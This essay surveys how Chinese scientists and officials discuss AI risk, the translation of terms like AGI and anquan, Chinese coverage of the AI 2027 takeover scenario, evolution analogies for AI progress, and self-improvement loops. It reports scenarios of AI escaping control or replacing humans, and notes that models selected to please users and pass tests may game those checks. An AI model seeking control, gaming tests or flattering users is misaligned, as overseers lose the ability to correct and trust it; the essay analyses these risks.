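# Chinese AI researchers on AI risk, and AI progress described as a long evolution

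## Who speaks about AI risk in China and how to read what they say

Chinese scientists have talked publicly about the dangers of advanced AI since about 2020, and far more often since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their worries include misuse, such as a chatbot helping someone make a dangerous chemical, and AI systems that people can no longer control. Many of these scientists, along with people at AI companies, also describe AI progress as a form of evolution, whether as a continuation of the history of life, slow progress through stages, or software that has started to improve itself.

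Chinese discussion of AI risk is easy for foreigners to misread because most of it is in Chinese, takes place in a one-party state, and reaches them through a handful of translators. Some Western analysts see a scientific community that shares the fears of its Western colleagues, while others see a government that uses the word "safety" to mean censorship. Both groups can cite real documents in support of their reading.

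### Scientists, laboratories and companies

Professors matter more in this debate in China than in the United States. Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that technology executives often dominate American arguments about AI policy. In China, business leaders mostly stay out of public debate, and academics fill the government's advisory bodies. The best known is Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work he did in the United States. He moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. As of 2024, Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on a national committee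 on AI governance.

These people are insiders. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, and notes that university presidents are generally Party officials. Yao, Xue and Zeng all helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing institutions that began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It represents China abroad and, as of mid-2025, did not test models itself. Its leaders claim government support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though they could not establish what the relationship is.

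Two state-backed laboratories come up often in discussions of AI risk in China. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research organisation founded in 2018, built some of China's first large language models. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, has been writing since 2015 about machines overtaking the human brain. Shanghai AI Laboratory does more safety research than almost anyone else in the country. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a national standards group on AI safety, and according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, his vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. University groups at Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan also publish technical safety work. In 2024 Sheehan found that top universities produced much of China's research in this area, while the country's leading AI companies produced rather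 little.

The companies have looser ties to the state. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a quantitative trading firm and makes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Z.ai, still often called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it became the first Chinese company to sign a set of international safety commitments. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax, which makes language and video models, are younger firms funded by investors and customers. Alibaba (the Qwen models) and Tencent (Hunyuan) are large internet companies with many other businesses.

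All of them are within the state's reach. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that a company must file any model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before legally launching it. In the interview *Topology of "China AI"*, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company says that DeepSeek also needs approval from the propaganda department of Hangzhou's Party committee for its outside communications. He attributes this more to cities protecting their successful firms than to orders from Beijing. His account deserves some caution because he doesn't work for DeepSeek, but if true, it would help explain why the company says so little.

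Finally, some organisations work specifically on safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing group outside government, tests models and convenes Chinese and foreign experts. It also publishes an English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that foreign readers rely on heavily. Zeng Yi's institute, Beijing-AISI, serves as a safety institute for the city of Beijing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, also evaluates models.

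### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the same. If this loop ran fast enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability. Chinese companies more often speak of self-evolution (自进化), a looser term that can also cover a program revising its own instructions. Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

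As early as 2021, Gao Wen and his co-authors argued in a paper discussed by Sheehan that an AGI might improve itself recursively until it far surpassed human thinking, and that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Not everyone near the state ranks the danger so high. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a large state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could bring a loss of control but gives the problem medium-to-low priority, because it thinks this is unlikely in the near term.

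The Chinese name for AGI causes most of the trouble. 通用人工智能 can mean AGI, and it can also mean merely "general-purpose AI", in contrast to software built for one job. China's five-year plan of March 2026 contains a sentence that encourages work on several technologies, including agents and embodied AI (AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body), and that ends with the words 探索通用人工智能发展路径. A translator can render them in either of two ways:

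- "explore development paths for artificial general intelligence"
- "explore development paths for general-purpose AI"

The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* interpreted the plan as making human-level AI a national goal. A commenter replied that "general-purpose" was the better translation, which would mean that Beijing wants more versatile software. That would also explain why the aim gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, which had puzzled the post's author.

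The same confusion arose in 2023, when the Politburo called for attention to 通用人工智能 and Jiang and Feng, in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, reported this in English as concern with AGI. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the term as the opposite of "specialised" AI. Translators at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, used "general purpose AI" in one translation, explaining that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system.

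The Chinese term for AGI sometimes means more than versatile AI. Gao's 2021 paper plainly concerns AGI in the strong sense, and GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* quotes a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily* that includes autonomy and creativity. Analysts disagree about what the leadership wants. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is a top-priority state project. Among other evidence, he cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry have backed since 2020. (English-language accounts sometimes confuse this institute with BAAI, a separate body.) Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI and want to put AI to practical use. Because the Chinese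 term fits both views, the evidence for either has to come from budgets, institutions and what officials do.

The other ambiguous word is anquan (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Party leaders have for years wanted AI to be anquan, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judged from the context that they had in mind national security and China's own control over the technology, rather than machines escaping human control, as an English reader might assume. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee issued a decision calling for oversight of AI anquan. Here he leaned towards "safety", because the clause appears in a passage on public safety, near food, drugs and biosafety. He also found that the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere.

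The political meaning of "AI safety" is prominent in China's technical standards. One early standard for chatbots, translated by CSET, lists more than 30 risks. It covers risks that would be familiar anywhere, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, but also sets rules for answering questions about China's political system. According to China Media Project, a set of 2025 standards lists violations of "core socialist values" first and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. China Daily reported that a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, writing on the regulator's website about a later official framework, listed national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity together as things to protect. A Chinese official who endorses "AI safety" may mean any or all of these.

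### What a public statement can prove

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives the most careful account of how much an accurately translated statement reveals about its author's beliefs. The essay covers Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China. Experts there generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and occasionally one acts as a mouthpiece. But they have a good deal of freedom where the leadership has not made up its mind, and what they choose to say then is some evidence of what they think. Silence is weak evidence, so if no laboratory director criticises government AI policy, a foreign reader learns very little about whether directors agree with it.

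Most of the speeches the essay draws on were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not promoted in English. According to the essay, this makes it unlikely that the warnings are a show for foreigners, as some Western sceptics suspect. Vanity is a more plausible motive, since a scientist may want to belong to a worldwide class of farsighted experts. One check is to compare what scientists say with the resources committed to safety. Huang signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause on training the largest models, yet BAAI has not produced much safety research. Zhou took up the subject later, and his laboratory has put staff and money into it.

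Commercial motives can encourage both warnings about AI and talk of AGI. Zhang Bo, who has warned about uncontrollable AI for years, is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. This doesn't make him insincere, but it gives him a reason to stress the problem. In *Topology of "China AI"*, the interviewer suggests that Chinese founders use the term AGI for prestige and government subsidies, and the engineer agrees, except about DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* disputes the common portrayal of DeepSeek as the only believer in AGI, and quotes the head of Z.ai on how he expects to reach it.

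The same names recur across documents on AI risk, so these documents are not independent evidence of what "Chinese scientists" think. Yao and Xue co-wrote a prominent 2023 paper on extreme AI risks with Western scientists, and both signed statements from a series of Chinese–Western meetings. Yao advised on an international scientific report about AI safety, and Zeng contributed to it. All three also appear in the 2025 safety association. A lack of public rebuttal does not show agreement either. The anonymous engineer says that members of China's national academies hold official rank equivalent to a minister's, and that this makes open criticism of them unthinkable.

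Translators are selective too. A newsletter on AI safety will naturally pick out speeches about catastrophe, while an organisation that monitors Chinese media control will pick out the political clauses. Each can translate every line accurately and still give a lopsided picture.

### A worked example: AI 2027 in the Chinese press

In early April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In one ending, AI kills everyone. China, which has a large part in the scenario, starts taking AGI seriously in mid-2026, concentrates its AI research around a fictional company called DeepCent, and steals an American company's model.

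Less than a day later, the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan published an article that also ran on two big platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its headline described a doomsday timeline in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027, and its summary ended with humans having only a few months left in charge of their own future. The article left out China's part in the scenario, including DeepCent, the theft, and the race between two countries. Someone who read only this version would have taken *AI 2027* for a forecast purely about technology.

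Censorship is the obvious explanation and may be the right one, but no public evidence shows who was responsible. The writer may have cut the passages to protect the account, an editor may have cut them, the publisher may have had a standing rule, or an official may have given an instruction.

The rest of the coverage suggests there was no general ban. Readers in China could still open the scenario's own website without special software. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, users argued about chip controls, the rivalry with America and whether the authors were prejudiced against China, in a thread with about 155,000 views. A columnist on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up and joked that it already had. One blogger retold nearly everything, including the stolen model and Taiwan, under the label "science fiction", and 24 people had looked at the post by 18 April. Small audiences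 may partly explain why nobody intervened.

Other omissions may have more ordinary causes. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. The clip leaves out the sections on racing China, on AI that turns against its makers, and on whether superintelligence could transform science. But it consists of the first four sections in order, so the uploader may simply have stopped there. Several Chinese pieces also give the scenario's length as 76 pages, when it has 71. Their writers probably copied from one another, and at least one small site that repeats the mistake also leaves out China. One editor's cut could therefore spread to many outlets and look like a policy to readers abroad.

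Some commenters on Zhihu wondered whether Americans had written *AI 2027* to influence policy in Washington. Whether or not they were right, American statements have motives behind them too, since companies that warn about AI also sell it. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected that China had no parallel conversation about the risks, and he worried that America would therefore not go fast enough. By then Yao, Xue and Zeng had been warning about the risks in public for years. The same month, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's leaders were pushing for AGI, and that the story of a race served Western corporate interests. He also admitted, as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* records, that he had no view into China's defence sector.

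## AI progress described as a long evolution

Some people in China describe AI as a continuation of the history of life, in which machines may one day succeed humans, or as a slow passage through stages. Evolution took millions of years, but the comparison doesn't imply that there is plenty of time with AI. The two best-known scientists who talk this way, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo, don't draw that conclusion.

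### Huang Tiejun and the successor to the brain

Huang, the chairman of BAAI, has linked AI with evolution for more than a decade. In a 2015 article, which *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises, he asked whether people could build a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier, because engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or simulation, and electronic parts can in principle be smaller and faster than nerve cells. Such a machine could also run without rest, cooperate with any number of others and improve itself. Huang expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could overtake them.

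Huang was mostly hopeful about what would follow. He thought a superbrain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are, and that humanity could escape the limits of the body by merging into the superbrain's "even more magnificent" evolution. Humans would then become part of their successor. He admitted that he might be too optimistic, and that nobody could yet say whether the machines would be angels or devils.

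By 2021 he had co-written the paper with Gao Wen that called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion. The paper treated evolution as an engineering method, in which an evolutionary algorithm produces candidate rules at random, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. It called this a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values, but conceded that reproducing the human value system this way would be extremely difficult and that only a simulation of a whole brain could do it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reasonably calls the passage incoherent. The underlying problem is still serious, because human values came out of a particular biological history and there is no obvious reason why a machine without that history would share them.

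In later remarks Huang said AI is frightening because it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people. In 2024 he forecast that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as humans do and do anything humans can do, orders of magnitude faster. He asked what would be left for us. He has kept his forecast for AGI near 2045 since 2015.

Huang also sorts dangers by how quickly they become obvious. The danger of the first atomic bomb was obvious at once. Pollution from chemical fertilisers built up gradually and was hard to measure, but it still did a lot of damage. He puts the flood of low-quality text from language models in this second group.

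His advice has been less consistent. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and in mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. This is implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview he said that the right response to risk was to speed up defences rather than slow down AI. Elsewhere he has called for investing as much in handling risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. He has also described AGI as the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation, which would spread into space while humans watched over the Earth.

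Huang compares AI with life most fully in an early 2026 interview, translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. *Nature* had just published BAAI's paper on Emu3, a model that handles text, images and video by a single method. Huang said that until 2018, people designed machine intelligence and controlled every piece of its logic. With the first GPT model, he said, developers began to train systems on data and let abilities emerge. He prefers to read the "generative" in "generative AI" as "evolutionary generation", by analogy with life arising from non-living matter and growing more complex, though most people think it refers to generating text and pictures.

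Huang explains the analogy through the way language models learn. A model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. If the prediction is wrong, training adjusts the model's parameters, and if it is right, training reinforces the connections that produced it. The Transformer, the network design behind most language models, corresponds to DNA because its structure determines what the system can do, and the data correspond to the environment, whose pressure shapes the system over time. Huang thinks all intelligence amounts to prediction, whether an animal is deciding to flee or a person is reading economic trends. He excludes diffusion models, a kind of generative AI that makes pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step, because he thinks they fail to capture the deeper relationships among things.

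Part of this comparison is sound. Nobody wrote the rules a language model uses to compose a sentence, just as nobody designed the eye, and both existed long before anyone could explain them. But the process Huang describes looks more like one animal learning than a species evolving. Training changes a single model and needs neither reproduction nor a population of competing variants. Each adjustment goes in the direction that reduces the error, whereas mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs, and this difference matters a great deal for speed.

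Huang also argues that builders need not understand the principles first. He notes that the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature, and that researchers who waited for a complete theory might not have AI even in 300 years. He says the priority now is engineering and scale. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which listed models that nobody can interpret among the main sources of danger. The Wright brothers also mostly endangered themselves, while an AI system that escapes control could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

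In the same interview he says that AGI already exists "to a certain extent", if the term means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks. If it requires self-awareness, he thinks the question is open. This is compatible with his forecast for about 2045, which concerns machines that perceive the world as people do and far outperform them. But by Huang's own account, "evolutionary generation" took only eight years to go from the first GPT to a partial AGI.

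### A faster and more hopeful version

Tianqiao Chen, founder of the Chinese internet company Shanda Group, also describes AI progress as evolution and focuses on its speed. According to zhangxinyue (2025), in *Humanity Must Entangle With Superintelligence to Survive, Argues Tianqiao Chen*, he sees biological brains losing their monopoly on intelligence while evolution in silicon runs millions of times faster than in nature. He proposes what he calls entanglement, in which people build human will, memory and moral weight into the structure of machine intelligence so that humanity survives inside the new "God" when it wakes up.

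This is close to what Huang hoped for in 2015. In both cases, someone would still have to show that the values put into a machine remain after training and when the machine is much more capable. The 2021 paper found it hard to show even that they remain after training.

### Zhang Bo's stages

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua divides the history of AI into generations, and his account does not include a successor species. Expert systems, which followed rules written by people, were rigid and could do little. Machine learning from data is more powerful, but it is fragile and hard to control or explain. For years Zhang has advocated a third generation, which should fix these faults by combining knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power.

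He sees the road to AGI as three stages of interaction, which ChinaTalk sets out:

- language models interact with people
- AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, interact with the virtual world
- embodied AI interacts with the physical world

Each stage adds a kind of feedback. A chatbot gets feedback on whether a person liked its answer, an agent on whether its program runs, and a robot on whether a cup it is handling breaks. Zhang thinks most AI research has wrongly treated thought as separate from the body, and that real intelligence requires perceiving the world, acting on it and learning from the result. Other senior figures describe similar sequences. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory also puts physical interaction last, and Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua, adds a biological stage after it.

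This account gives a sound reason, independent of biology, to expect slow progress. A developer can train a model on text as fast as the chips allow, but a robot learning from physical events, such as a cup falling, has to wait for them to happen. Companies can reduce some of this delay with simulation and with many robots working at once, though ChinaTalk judges that a cycle of improvement running through the physical world would still be far slower than one made only of software. The same article notes that Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, which gives them an incentive to prefer theories in which chips matter less. This incentive doesn't make the theory wrong, but it makes agreement among Chinese researchers weaker evidence for it than it looks. If AI can be improved mostly through software, robots may not limit the pace of progress at all.

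Zhang expects AI to take a long time to develop, but this has not reassured him. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, he said that people used to expect to lose control of robots only once the robots were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control while the machines were still rudimentary. He was referring to neural networks, whose behaviour even their makers struggle to steer. Among present dangers, he stressed algorithmic bias and deepfake fraud. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons.

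He also believes that intelligence and control inherently conflict. A machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so its makers can't also expect complete obedience. Zhang thinks people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence, and he wants such machines restricted. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he probably means a system with lasting goals of its own, an understanding of its situation and the ability to plan. He recommends legal penalties and public pressure to deal with deliberate misuse. He also wants thorough testing, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance for accidents. He has repeatedly called for international standards.

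Zhang's stages place AGI in a sequence of events, and in his view the problem of control begins in the first stage and gets worse.

### Long gestation

The reassuring use of stages is more common in commentary. Zhou Shuchun is chief researcher at the China Watch Institute, part of the newspaper China Daily. Zhou (2025) argues in *AI ascent calls for people to fasten seat belts* that disruptive technologies from the steam engine to the internet have needed long gestation periods, and that AI is no exception. Zhou worries that people who rely on AI will lose the ability to think critically, and that nobody can predict what a language model will output. But Zhou also holds that technology advances regardless of what people want, and that a country at the front of innovation must not hesitate.

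The historical claim is reasonable, but it is hard to say when AI's slow development began. AI has been a research field since 1956, and the first mathematical models of neural networks are older. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before railways spread, and railways then transformed whole countries within a few decades. If AI follows that pattern, the slow part may already be over, so the same history could also support an argument for urgency.

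A president of Zhejiang University made a similar remark in an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. He wrote that brain-inspired computing, like every other technology in history, would not arrive overnight. By his figures, the largest such system had on the order of a hundred million neurons, about as many as a mouse, while a human brain has 60 to 100 billion, a gap of several hundredfold or more. That gap is a good reason to expect delay, but only for machines that copy the brain in hardware. In 2015, Huang expected AI to come by something like that route. By 2026 he had put his confidence in Transformers and data, which don't depend on brain-like hardware.

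Li Deyi, a veteran Chinese AI researcher, takes the longest view of AI progress, describing three cognitive revolutions in human history in *智创未来，未来已来* (roughly, "intelligence creates the future, and the future has arrived"; Li, 2025). The first was writing and education, which let people pass knowledge down the generations. The second was science and technology, which transformed the world over the past 500 years. AI has started the third, in which human and machine intelligence live and create together. Writing is about 5,000 years old, so the second revolution came some 4,500 years after the first, and the third came 500 years after the second. If the sequence is taken seriously, it gives little reason to expect the next step to be slow, though three points are too few to establish a law and a different historian would choose different ones.

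### The same language in the West

Western writers have also described machines as evolving. At an event at Fudan University in June 2025, the German political scientist Christopher Coenen traced Western ideas of superintelligence back to the English satirist Samuel Butler. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler proposed in a newspaper letter that machines were evolving and would eventually rule over people.

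The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea popular. In a talk published as Edge's *The Singularity*, he described a coming merger of human and machine intelligence as "the cutting edge of evolution on our planet". Huang's hope of merging with the superbrain sounds much like this. Kurzweil's best-known book, published in 2005 and translated into Chinese, also puts the singularity in 2045, close to the dates Huang has forecast. Huang may have arrived at the date independently, but the resemblance makes it hard to attribute his view to a distinctively Chinese way of thinking.

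Some Americans also describe AI progress as gradual. In *Welcome To The Next Phase Of Human Evolution*, the anthropologist Jablonski (2015) called thinking machines the latest development in a human tradition that began more than 5,000 years ago with clay tablets and knotted cords as memory aids. Her history starts at about the same point as Li's.

Geoffrey Hinton, the British-Canadian computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, presented the succession version in Shanghai in July 2025, in a talk called "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" He has used that title for almost all his talks since leaving Google in 2023, according to Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*. Hinton usually argues that digital minds have an advantage no animal has, because many identical copies of a model can learn from different data and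 then pool what they have learned, while most of what a person knows dies with them. If he is right, biology is a poor guide to how fast AI will advance.

The audience in Shanghai nodded gravely, but Dong thought this would change little, because defining the greatest risk of AI has itself become an area of international competition. Similar caution applies to describing AI progress as evolution, since that language can suit both a company that wants investment and a government that wants calm.

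Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives the gentlest version. Zhou supports the idea of long gestation by quoting Altman's statement that the singularity "happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". But Altman also said that AI had crossed the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns, and ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI is aiming for AI that builds its own next generation by 2028. Altman is mainly claiming that progress will feel continuous to the people living through it. Continuous progress can still be very fast, like the growth of money at a high interest rate.

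### How much time would evolution give?

The reassuring argument is easier to test once it has been written out:

1. AI develops as life developed.
2. Life developed slowly.
3. So AI will develop slowly.
4. Slow development leaves people enough time to adapt.

No one quoted above defends all four steps. Zhou comes closest, but relies on the history of technology rather than biology. The argument fails in several places, though it is a natural one to draw from talk of evolution.

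If the first three steps were true in detail, AI would need about 35,000 years to go through as many generations as separate us from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. This counts each new leading AI model as one generation and assumes that a new one appears every seven weeks. The human and chimpanzee lines split roughly 6.5 million years ago, which is 260,000 generations at 25 years each. Estimates of the date differ by a few million years, but that makes no difference here.

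Nobody forecasts anything like that. In 2024, Huang forecast that machines would match everything humans can do within 20 years. At the same pace, companies would release about 150 leading models in that time. To release 260,000, they would need a new one every 40 minutes.

One might reply that a model is the wrong unit, and Huang's own account suggests a different one. He describes each prediction as an attempt, followed by a correction. In practice, training usually gathers many predictions into one update of the parameters, and a large model may go through hundreds of thousands of updates. If an update takes ten seconds, 260,000 of them take a month. The answer depends entirely on what one decides to call a generation:

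| One "generation" of AI | Time needed for 260,000 |
| --- | --- |
| A new leading model every seven weeks | about 35,000 years |
| A new model every week | about 5,000 years |
| A new model every day | about 700 years |
| A training update every ten seconds | about 30 days |

The analogy can't be used to predict how long AI will take, because it gives both 30 days and 35,000 years. Chen's version also depends on the speed assumed. If evolution in silicon is a million times faster than in nature, the period since humans split from chimpanzees shrinks to six and a half years. The advocates of patience make the same comparison but assume a different speed.

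The comparison fails mainly because the steps differ in size. Mutations are random with respect to what the organism needs, most do nothing useful, and the useful ones usually take many generations to spread through a population. Engineers can see what went wrong and fix it. They can also use ten times as much computing power, copy a method that a rival published last month, or go back to last year's design if the new one fails. Even the individual updates during training, which no engineer chooses, are calculated to reduce the error. So there is no reason why 150 designed steps should achieve only as much as 150 biological ones.

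The second premise is also weaker than it sounds, because evolution has no single speed that would carry over to AI. Human evolution was slow partly because humans take decades to grow up and have children. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes and can evolve resistance to an antibiotic within days in a laboratory.

A more modest claim, that complex abilities build up through long trial and error rather than appearing all at once, seems plausible for AI and fits Huang's account of training. But it can't be used to estimate how long AI will take, and neither can the age of the human lineage. That depends on factors such as computing power, data, investment, how much of the research AI can do itself, and whether the remaining problems require experiments in the physical world. Zhang Bo's emphasis on robots is relevant to this estimate.

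The fourth step would be doubtful even if progress were slow. Time only helps people who notice a problem and can act on it. In Huang's example of fertiliser pollution, the damage was gradual and people were slow to measure it. If AI gradually took over decisions in companies and governments, each transfer might seem sensible, and people might never have a clear reason to object.

### Yang Qingfeng's cracked rock

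Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University who works on the ethics of technology, disputes the common view that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages of one continuous development. Yang (2025) argues in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* that the development of AI in practice resembles a rock full of cracks that has not yet split.

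Yang identifies four claims in the view that AI progress is continuous. The first is that the types of AI follow from each other, so that even superintelligence is an improved tool. The second is that the level of intelligence rises steadily, from imitating humans to matching and then surpassing them. The third is that AI develops like a ladder, with programmable computers, machine learning and deep learning on the lower rungs, models tuned to follow instructions on a higher one, and AGI further up. The fourth is that superintelligence is the last stage in the continuous evolution of agents. He concedes that this view is extremely tempting.

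He contrasts it with three kinds of rupture. The technological rupture occurs when AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent that acts by itself. The philosophical one occurs when a superintelligent system becomes a subject of knowledge, something that knows things in its own right. The third, which he calls ontological, concerns existence itself, and he describes it as an upgrade and a leap of being. This is the hardest of the three to define, and it is unclear how anyone could tell whether it had happened.

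The first rupture is the most useful. Someone using a spreadsheet decides every step, while someone who gives an AI agent a goal and access to their email and bank account lets it choose the steps. The model might be only slightly better than last year's, so a graph of test scores would show no break. But the person's relationship to the machine has changed, and a safety test designed for the spreadsheet won't reveal much about the agent. This is a good reason not to assume that the next stage will bring only familiar problems because past progress was smooth.

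Someone who sees AI progress as continuous could answer that agents also improved gradually, from completing one step to completing hundreds, and that Yang has drawn a sharp boundary through a gradual change. This objection has some merit, and Yang's own image of a rock that has cracked but not split allows for it. He also doesn't say when the cracks will open, so his argument is compatible with superintelligence being near or far. It only removes one reason to expect that progress towards superintelligence will be orderly.

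His objection applies more strongly to the ladder than to the comparison with life, because the history of life also has breaks, such as the first cells with a nucleus and the first animals. Someone who models AI progress on biology would therefore expect long quiet periods and occasional upheavals.

### What happens to the predecessors

If AI continues the evolution of life, that would be worrying, because nothing in evolution protects older forms when more capable ones appear. Several other human species have lived since our line separated from that of the chimpanzees, and all of them are extinct. Neanderthals shared Europe with modern humans for some thousands of years, so a slow process did not save them. Chimpanzees are still alive, but they are endangered, and their future depends largely on what people do with their forests. People put them in this position because they wanted the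 land, without hating chimpanzees.

This is roughly what Hinton fears when he asks whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence. It is also a problem for the hopeful versions, because Huang's merger and Chen's entanglement both depend on the successor bringing its predecessors along, and evolution gives no general reason to expect that.

One answer from defenders of a shared future is that evolution also produces cooperation. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma, philosophers at Xiamen University, distinguish a society with one kind of intelligent being from a society with several. They use evolutionary theory and game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to argue that humans and AI could live together in harmony. Li expects the same of his third revolution, and Coenen, speaking at Fudan, described people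 co-evolving with superintelligence and understanding themselves better as a result.

Biology has examples of lasting cooperation. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy inside our cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. But cooperation tends to last when each side has something the other needs and can't easily get elsewhere. People clearly meet that condition now, since AI depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence with its own robots and factories might not need people. An argument that harmony is possible is therefore useful, but it falls well short of showing that harmony is likely.

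Hinton's own answer also comes from evolution. He told Zhao (2025) that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. Because evolution made mothers care about their infants, he argued, developers should try to build superintelligent systems that care about people in a similar way. He added that he had held this view for only a few months. The example shows that an intelligent creature can want to protect a helpless one, but this care evolved under specific conditions, in which mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. AI systems are under no such pressure unless people create it.

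Others reject the idea that AI is a species. *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* (Xie, 2025) treats AI as a small part of the long history of automation. On this view, people need not fear a rival form of life, but the title shows that Xie still thinks AI could destroy them. A machine can kill people without having descendants or a will to survive. At the same Fudan event, Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University, called the pursuit of superintelligence a "dangerous fantasy", which likewise combines doubt about the evolutionary story with worry about its consequences.

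The best reply to the alarming reading is probably that AI development is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Companies decide which models to train, test and release, and customers decide which ones to pay for, so a model that is useless or visibly dangerous is less likely to have successors. People bred mostly friendly dogs from wolves in much the same way.

But breeders get the traits they select for, which are not always the traits they want. If companies select models for pleasing users and passing tests, they may get models that do both well but still aren't what the companies wanted. The reply also assumes that people will keep doing the selecting, but companies in both China and the United States have begun to hand parts of that work to the models.

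## Self-evolution: how Chinese laboratories talk about AI that improves itself

Chinese AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and they usually call this self-evolution.

In a ChinaTalk article on how China hopes to reach AGI, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab contrasts two loops through which AI might improve itself. Leading American laboratories mostly bet on a software loop, while many Chinese scientists and executives describe one that passes through a body in the physical world. Qian also argues that Chinese laboratories are building the software loop anyway, without calling it that. Her account of the two loops holds up well, but her claim that the laboratories don't call their work a software loop was already doubtful in March 2026 and is now out of date.

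### The software loop and the embodied loop

In the software loop, AI does the work of an AI company's own engineers:

1. A model writes the code for experiments on how to build and train models.
2. It runs the experiments and analyses the results.
3. The company uses whatever worked to train the next model.
4. The next model is better at the first two steps, so the next round can go faster.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described such a cycle in January 2026. He expected AI to be able to do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Coding is the natural place to start because AI research consists largely of writing and running programs, and a computer can often check by itself whether a program works. Some people doubt that the rest of a laboratory's work will be as easy to automate, since it includes coordinating teams and managing projects.

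Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, described the embodied loop in an interview shortly before his company went public. Developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can make judgements about the physical world. They then give it "hands and feet", so that it can use a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. When the system acts, the result comes back as a signal that changes the model. A robot might predict that a drawer will slide open, then pull it and find that it sticks. The robot then uses that failure to correct its expectations about drawers and its way of pulling.

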